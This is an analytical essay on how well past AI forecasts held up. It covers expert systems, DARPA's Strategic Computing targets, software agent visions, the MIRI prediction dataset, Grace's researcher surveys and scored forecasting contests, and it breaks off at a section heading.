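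Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Under one of its rules, roughly, an organism that was gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic was probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked up every rule with that conclusion and checked the conditions. If it couldn't work out a condition from other rules, it prompted the doctor for it. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

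XCON, originally called R1, worked forwards from the facts. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as long lists of components, and somebody had to make sure that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. XCON started with the customer's list and looked for a rule that matched the current state of the order. One rule might add a missing cable, and another might assign a circuit board to a slot. Each change could trigger new rules, and the program continued until the configuration was finished. It did this long job with little human direction. XCON differed from a modern agent mainly because it rarely encountered anything unexpected, since every possible part was already in its database.

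Both programs performed well at the tasks they were built for. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind test in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members tested. MYCIN never went into routine use, but XCON did, and by 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system.

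A 1984 article in *Fortune* described enthusiasts' hope that specialists would pool their knowledge in a diagnostic system "superior to any doctor", but correctly predicted that systems which routinely beat human experts would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". Senior researchers were worried too. At a panel that year, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too far ahead of results. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, profitable programs and had little to do with human-level machines. By that more modest standard, the enthusiasts were partly right, since some of the programs did make money.

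The rules failed outside their field because they covered only what their writers had thought of. In a 1984 essay, the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die long before the course was over. MYCIN had no rules for treating the diarrhoea first, as a doctor would, and no way to detect that something was missing.

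Adding more rules helped only up to a point. XCON grew to thousands of rules, which DEC's staff had to keep rewriting as the company's products changed.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has the fullest archive of agent predictions from this period. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) laid out a plan for "machine intelligence" that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the whole effort as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme.

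DARPA chose three military applications. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was to scout a battlefield without a driver. The Pilot's Associate was to monitor a fighter aircraft, revise the mission plan and take spoken orders. The battle management system was to forecast an enemy's moves for naval commanders, compare possible responses and write the orders. DARPA wanted autonomous vehicles to accept "high-level goal statements or task descriptions", which is close to what people now expect of an agent.

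Clinton Kelly of DARPA wanted targets for the vehicle that would push the research along, so they were not neutral forecasts. According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme by Roland and Shiman (2002), he asked computer vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable, thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After the researchers objected, he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard. It is still fair to score the targets, because DARPA stated in its published plan that it believed the programme's goals were achievable.

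The vehicle's targets in the table come from *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985), and the speech targets from DARPA's plan. The results come from Roland and Shiman's book, the National Academies, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws heavily on that book.

| Application | Date | Target | Result |
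|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | 1985 | Follow 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | 1 km at about 3 km/h in May; passed a harder test at up to 10 km/h in November |
| Land vehicle | 1986 | Follow 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h and avoid small obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| Land vehicle | 1987 | Cross 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | Several kilometres of rough country at 3.5 to 5 km/h, with about 75% of runs completed |
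| Land vehicle | 1988 | Plan and drive 20 km through a road network, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the project in April |
| Land vehicle | 1989 | Cross 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | No attempt |
| Land vehicle | 1990 | Drive 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h and 20 km of woodland | No attempt |
| Pilot's Associate | 1989 | Recognise 200 words from any speaker in cockpit noise | Designers settled for about 50 commands |
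| Pilot's Associate | About 1991 | Help to fly real missions (an Air Force goal of 1988) | Never entered service |
| Battle management | 1988 | Recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in low noise | Over 90% accuracy on 1,000 words by 1987 |
| Battle management | No date | Generate and compare plans for commanders | By 1987, cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes |

Good Science Project reports that the vehicle ran at 20 km/h in 1986, but the National Academies date that speed to 1987. If the later date is right, the vehicle was a year behind schedule on road speed and roughly on schedule in cross-country driving when the project stopped.

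The vehicle passed its public tests, yet it became one of the programme's biggest disappointments. The tests were easier than they looked. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, steering by its camera for 870 metres, but DARPA's rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the way. Over the following months the engineers found that the vision software behaved differently from day to day. It lost the road when low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the surface or when there was mud on the tarmac. Software that assumed flat ground failed on hills, and the version for hills failed on curves. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but failed in a parking lot.

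The engineers at Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, had little time to solve the general problem, because another demonstration was always a few months away. They made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration. The sensors could reliably detect only objects two or three feet high, so the team chose cross-country routes without smaller obstacles. The recorded speeds are accurate, but the vehicle reached them on ground selected for it. A panel reviewed the project in November 1987, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised it as "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones soon afterwards. The Army, for which DARPA had intended the vehicle, showed little interest in it.

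DARPA had also counted on much faster computers. In its plan, it estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second for vision, and elsewhere a trillion for the long-range goals. According to the National Academies, such vehicles had reached about 100 million instructions per second in 1989, at most a hundredth of the estimated need.

Even so, the goal for road speed was nearly right. The National Academies give the original target as 80 km/h by 1990. ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer from examples of human driving, passed that speed in 1991. A group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h on the autobahn before 1990, but its system did not detect obstacles, and shadows or puddles could confuse it. Both systems were designed to follow roads, and neither came close to a vehicle that could scout a battlefield.

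In a cockpit simulation in March 1988, the Pilot's Associate diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised on evasive action. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, but better computers would in time provide the sixfold speed-up it needed. Making the parts work together was much harder. The design combined five expert systems, each with its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers found a way to reduce the conflicts by inferring what the pilot was trying to do, but the system still couldn't recognise some manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. Two Air Force managers wrote in 1991 that the design had often needed "nonexistent technology".

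Battle management went much better. The developers installed their system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where it received the same live data as the real command centre, and naval officers tried each version and reported its faults. The first of five planned expert systems was working by August 1986. A Pentagon insider had dismissed such programmes as "duds" in the *Washington Post* in 1984, and was wrong about this one. DARPA had imagined a system that would infer the enemy's intentions and improve its own rules after every engagement, but the Navy got a narrower tool that made certain planning tasks about ten times faster and left people in charge.

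In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The announcement helped persuade the United States to start its own programmes. The Japanese planners chose logic programming, in which a computer deduces answers from facts and rules, and machines that could make many deductions at once. By 1992 they had spent about $400 million and built such machines, but they hadn't produced the promised computers that could converse and translate, and few people outside the project used the hardware. The outcome was similar to that of DARPA's vehicle, whose engineers reached several of the measurable targets without achieving the ability itself.

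### Software agents, 1994 to 2007

In the 1990s the word "agent" moved from robots to programs that would run errands on a computer network. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab set out the idea in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". Maes wanted to avoid hand-written rules, so an e-mail agent would watch how its user dealt with messages and store each situation with the user's response. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for similar situations, predicted what the user would do and calculated a confidence level for the prediction. The user set two thresholds for this confidence level. The agent acted if the level was above the "do-it" threshold, and made a suggestion and waited if it was above only the lower "tell-me" threshold.

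Maes and her students built prototypes that sorted e-mail, scheduled meetings, selected news and recommended music. The article mostly reports on these prototypes and is too vague to grade as a forecast. Within about ten years, millions of people were using music and book recommendations and automatic spam filters. These programs choose among items, and a bad choice does the user little harm. Software that arranged meetings with other people for its user remained rare.

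"The Semantic Web" opens with the most detailed prediction of the period, a short story about software agents. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, wrote the article with James Hendler and Ora Lassila for *Scientific American* in May 2001. In the story, Lucy and Pete's mother needs a course of physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, searches for well-rated therapists covered by her mother's insurance within 20 miles of her mother's home, and fits the appointments around the family's diaries. Pete dislikes the plan because he would have to drive across town in rush hour, so his agent searches again with stricter conditions. It finds a closer clinic but warns Pete that he will have to move a few less important appointments.

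This description would fit an agent in 2026, but Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila expected the agent to work differently. They expected clinics, insurers and everybody else to label their web pages with machine-readable meanings, so that an agent could combine the data without understanding ordinary language. They predicted major new abilities "in the near future", but gave no year. The plan depended on millions of organisations doing extra work before any agent existed to make that work useful.

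In 2007 Hendler, then editor of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, titled one of his columns "Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?" Forecasters rarely ask in print why their predictions haven't come true. The 2001 article had set no deadline, so the column doesn't formally resolve the prediction, but it is good evidence that one of the people who made it had expected to see more by then.

### How late the abilities came

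Some of these abilities arrived about on time, and others came decades late. Road-following at highway speed was at most a year late. DARPA also wanted computers to recognise sentences from any speaker, using a 10,000-word vocabulary, by 1992. Good Science Project reports that managers never had to lower this goal, but that doesn't show they reached it. Dictation software with a larger vocabulary was on sale by 1997, though each user had to train it first.

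Driving across a desert took longer. In 2005 a Stanford University car called Stanley covered 212 kilometres of desert in under seven hours, on a route that DARPA had supplied as a list of coordinates. This was far more than the 20 kilometres DARPA had planned for 1989, but it came 16 years later. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, and the theorem prediction 29 years late on a generous reading. By 2026 there is no longer any doubt that AI systems can find and prove important results.

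Agents like Lucy's took about 25 years to arrive. The products in the AI Agent Index that operate a web browser can search for clinics, compare them and fill in a booking form. They read ordinary web pages written for people, so nobody had to add machine-readable labels to them first. These abilities don't show whether a family should trust an agent to check the insurance.

Minsky's prediction has become hard to judge. By late 2026 machines write, program, translate and prove theorems, and arguably few compartments of intellect lie wholly outside their realm. If so, Minsky was about 30 years too early. Simon's twenty-year prediction is easier to judge, because it covered any work that a person can do. It is still false 46 years after its deadline. Even on office tasks, the strongest models fall short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff, and Simon's claim also covered manual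 work.

In this small sample, narrow abilities came soonest, and whole jobs took longest or haven't arrived. The sample can't show how much longer the rest will take. A forecaster who relied on the chess prediction would multiply every predicted wait by four, while one who relied on ALVINN would hardly change anything.

### What archives can show

People remember predictions for being bold and wrong. They have quoted Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" for decades, usually without the paragraph on the jobs that people would keep. They still repeat Darrach's quotation of Minsky, although Minsky disowned it at once. Shannon's sober forecasts are much less famous. Muehlhauser adds that most early publications on AI gave no dates at all, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. A success rate based on famous quotations would therefore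 be too low, and nobody knows by how much. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found experts generally overconfident, but it has the same problem because it drew its case studies from predictions that were already famous.

Successes also get left out of the record. Good Science Project remarks that people today would just call an expert system a software program. Once a company relied on one to check its orders, few people thought of this as a prediction about AI coming true.

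A dated plan such as DARPA's is much better evidence than a quotation, because DARPA wrote down its targets in advance, including both easy and hard ones. Even this record has gaps. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its support, because one of its office directors feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. The historians never got full access to the files, and found many of their best documents in the attics and basements of former staff.

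Archives are most useful for showing how a particular mistake came about. The vehicle's engineers passed one demonstration after another on a test track, and the records show why those successes were weak evidence of how it would perform on other roads. Researchers can also use archives to refute the excuse that nobody could have known better, since Shannon did. To learn how often predictions fail, they need a list compiled by a rule that doesn't depend on how famous each prediction became.

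## Collections of old predictions and surveys of AI researchers

The best-known list comes from the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Human-level AI is a broader target than an agent that can do long jobs on a computer, but a machine that reached it could presumably do those jobs too.

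### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 dates. Stuart Armstrong first turned each prediction into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the stated year if the predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the middle answer if a source reported several experts' answers. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

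Just over a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work sound important, but too far off for anyone to check during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the evidence for this habit weak. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

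The habit of saying "twenty years" suggests that many predictors had little evidence to go on. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed, and they had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. Even so, if human-level AI arrives in 2033, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2013 will have been right.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. The share of predictions that placed AI 16 to 25 years away was 34% for experts (21 of 62) and 39% for non-experts (13 of 33). Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014, but it rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Several people,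 including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then broke the predictions down by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Laypeople in this sample were therefore more cautious than experts, but the sample included very few laypeople. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so we can't tell from this sample which group was more accurate.

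Grace's research group in Berkeley, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the list, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The group removed duplicates, survey results, predictions about other kinds of AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median date stayed at 2030, but the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. This may be partly because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career.

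### Whether the field has always been over-hyped

For his 2016 review, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and tracked down the original forecasts, and he found that optimism about human-level machines was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. He was testing the common belief that AI researchers have been too optimistic in every decade, which leads many people to conclude that today's forecasts are probably too early as well. After 1973, most researchers had learned from the early failures. In 1977, John McCarthy guessed that the necessary breakthroughs would take between five and 500 years. The MIRI collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The expert-system boom of the early 1980s had a much narrower goal than human-level AI.

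Opinion was divided even near the end of the optimistic period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. No such machine existed by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong.

The arguments of the period's sceptics also varied in quality. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time had severe limits, and Muehlhauser judges him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser finds this unconvincing because Taube didn't explain why the same argument wouldn't rule out intelligence in a human brain.

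The field has therefore not always been over-hyped, at least for human-level AI. It had one long period of excessive optimism, which is not enough reason to discount every later forecast. Muehlhauser also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the MIRI collection. Of its 65 predictions, 46 came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

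### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Surveys avoid some of this bias because their organisers choose whom to ask instead of relying on people who volunteer a prediction. AI Impacts found that about half of the surveys it compared gave later dates than public statements by similar people, typically by around a decade.

Grace has led the largest series of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. The table's last two columns give the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task, or in every occupation.

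| Survey | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The response rates are low but normal for large expert surveys. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on the subject would not be especially likely to reply. The organisers paid each respondent $50 and compared samples of people who did and didn't respond. The biggest difference was that people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, which is a drawback for predictions about agents because companies build most agents.

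Besides these broad questions, the 2023 survey covered 39 specific tasks. Respondents estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person received four tasks and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged everyone's curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. This is usually called the median forecast, although it isn't the answer of the middle respondent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

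### How the milestones turned out

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. By his count, the 2016 respondents did well. Six milestones came earlier than the respondents' median date and six came later. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

The six milestones reached early all involved language, code or images, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, and all had a median predicted date of 2026. The late ones included three video games, folding laundry and telephone banking. Some of these may not be real misses, because respondents predicted what a laboratory could do if it chose to, while Alexander graded what somebody had done. Few laboratories were still working on Angry Birds, for example, so the lack of a result doesn't show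 that they couldn't have achieved one.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median date and none came later. That comparison is a little unfair because their earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander wrote. But eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the respondents gave them even a 10% chance. At most about three of the 32 should have come that early if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI system had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

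Most of these milestones need only a single answer or a game-playing program. The next table lists the ones that need an agent. All but telephone banking first appeared in 2023, so Alexander didn't grade them. Each of these had to be done without further human input.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator, including unusual requests | 2022 (2016 survey); 2027 (2022 survey) | Not met by 2023; hard to grade since |
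| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Probably met, but "secure" is open to dispute |
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it to score higher on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 | Probably met |
| Locate and fix a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | By 2033 | Arguably met in 2025 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2034 to 2047 | Disputed |
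| Run a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2034 to 2047 | Disputed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2034 to 2047 | No sign of it |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | After 2047 | Met in September 2026, though credit is disputed |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The milestone is fairly easy, because any improvement on one benchmark counts. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours, could very probably have done this in early 2026. An agent with that horizon could also build a simple payment website, but the survey required "secure payment integration", which automatic tests can't fully verify.

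The security milestone has a clearer date. In August 2025 DARPA reported that automated systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge had found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and written patches for 11. Specialist teams had spent two years building those systems for the purpose, which the survey's definition of "feasible" allows.

Predictions about AI doing research are harder to grade, because replicating a study or writing a good paper takes judgement as well as code. GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment at Epoch AI is evidence that AI can't yet do this work, but one failure doesn't prove it, especially if a laboratory can pick the best of many attempts.

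The respondents were most wrong about the mathematical milestone. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey gave as examples. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the agents may not have worked entirely without human input. Even so, the result came more than 20 years before the median date.

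### How the wording moved the dates

Grace and colleagues asked some questions in more than one way and got very different answers. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys.

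Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave a later date for the automation of all occupations than for AI being better at every task. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have made full automation seem further away. Another possible reason is that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The answers for single jobs also conflict with the forecast for tasks. Respondents expected AI to become able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after 2047, the year by which they thought it would probably be better at every task.

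A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated years for fixed probabilities ("how many years until there is a 50% chance?"), and the rest estimated probabilities for fixed years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). On the question about every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away (2040) and the second group's was 34 years away (2057). People with well-formed expectations would have given roughly the same answer either way.

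Wording caused a similar problem in a newer survey. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that its experts gave a 23% probability to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

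### Surveys since 2023

Grace ran her survey again in 2024, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the results were still forthcoming in October 2025. The most recent directly comparable shift is therefore from 2022 to 2023, when the predicted date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for specific tasks moved much less: of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year.

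The panel behind the 23% figure has produced newer forecasts from different people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for Grace's 2023 survey. Despite the extra time, they made a large error about programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard coding problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems.

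A later round included a question about time horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected an agent to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the public said 2037. All three groups expected an 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, which now looks too low. GPT-6 Astra has a work-week horizon at 50% success, which implies four to eight hours at 80% if the usual gap between the two holds. This estimate is rough because METR measured the model on newer tasks.

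Other groups now give much earlier dates for human-level AI than Grace's respondents did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 among participants in its 2025 forecasting survey, 17 years earlier than in Grace's. But those participants were volunteers, and their question covered only cognitive tasks, while Grace's also included physical work, so the difference doesn't measure how far AI researchers have changed their minds.

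### What a survey median is worth

Survey medians are a very poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The same researchers whose median answer was 2047 also gave answers equivalent to 2040, 2057 and 2116 in the same month. The sudden 13-year shift after 2022 is another bad sign. Forecasters with good evidence do change their minds, but a single year's news should rarely move a date that is decades away by that much.

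Medians for specific tasks deserve more trust, although they too have been unreliable. The 2016 survey was about right on average, but the 2022 survey was far too pessimistic about progress in language and code. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached and the actual order. Part of the problem seems to be that people judge how hard a task sounds and give a standard waiting time. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later.

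It is reasonable to expect AI to succeed at well-specified software tasks somewhat before the median predicted date, because recent predictions that missed were mostly too late. The same adjustment would be a mistake for wiring a house, where there has been no similar run of early successes. For whole occupations, there are almost no outcomes to check, so the median mainly reflects what researchers believed when they answered.

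## Forecasting contests with scored answers

Forecasting contest organisers fix the questions, deadlines and scoring rule before anyone answers. This avoids most of the problems with quotations. Every answer is scored, including those nobody would have remembered, and a forecaster can't claim afterwards that the question meant something else. Most contests also collect probabilities or ranges, so anyone can check whether the forecasters were too confident.

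Forecasts from contests with scored answers have been fairly accurate on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some high-stakes areas. Contests about AI are much smaller, and their results are more mixed.

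### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money. The forecasts covered horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using Metaculus's combined individual forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

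| Type of question | Examples | Forecast of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Too low |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar; total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

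Across all 69 questions, the errors roughly cancelled out and Prieto found no bias. Prieto doubts, with good reason, that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, although the table suggests this. None of the four types of question measured whether AI was doing useful work. Most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

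Prieto measured accuracy with a log score, which is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range and higher for one that puts more probability near the true value. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions with numerical answers on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread.

Both figures understate the forecasters' skill. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on Metaculus. Also, even a perfect forecaster does not always beat a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat that forecast on only two throws in three, because they correctly give the rarer totals a lower probability and so score worse when one comes up.

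Forecasts that were too optimistic usually missed by a lot, with the true value falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Accuracy did not improve with more forecasters or decline with more time until the deadline. Nearly all the deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release or soon after, so the tournament is weak evidence about forecasts of today's agents.

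### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A contest run by the website AI Digest was much closer to the subject of agents. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

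OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some starting values sharply. Where there are two starting values, the pace ratios in the table use the later one.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
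| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.1 to 0.2 |

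Luck partly explains why the RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts look almost perfect. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems. Some other strong models had not been tested, and a higher score from one of them would have made the forecast too low. On FrontierMath, people who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the outcome, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The group still did better than Epoch AI's own analyst, who wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%.

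Among the benchmarks, forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate. A few dozen people explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in what they wrote. Some respondents thought the test sounded hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

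The OSWorld forecast was also too low. A model can do many of the tasks by typing commands, but the more cautious forecasters thought that the tasks required interpreting images of the screen, which language models did badly. The test's maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025, so the 72.6% is not strictly comparable with the 24.5% that respondents started from.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median was too high, and [AI 2027](#) overshot on it too.

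Respondents argued that companies train their models hard for this test, and that scores often climb quickly once they begin to rise. Epoch AI accepts these arguments and is slightly puzzled that they led to the wrong answer. The reason may be partly that the forecast score of 88% was very hard to reach. All the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do as well as all of them combined.

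Some respondents also saw an outdated starting value of 55% for this test, because the organisers took several weeks to update the figures after o3. This can't explain the miss, since a low starting value should have made the forecasts lower.

An outdated figure contributed to the revenue miss. The $4.7 billion shown to respondents included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for at most roughly 40% of the miss. Some people may also have forecast the whole year's revenue instead of the annualised rate, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this. The main cause was that revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

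Even a group that expected very fast progress badly underestimated how much customers would pay, which counts against the popular view that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly. But the revenue figure doesn't separate agents from chatbots, so we can't tell how much of the revenue came from customers delegating long tasks.

### Risk ratings, ranges and timelines

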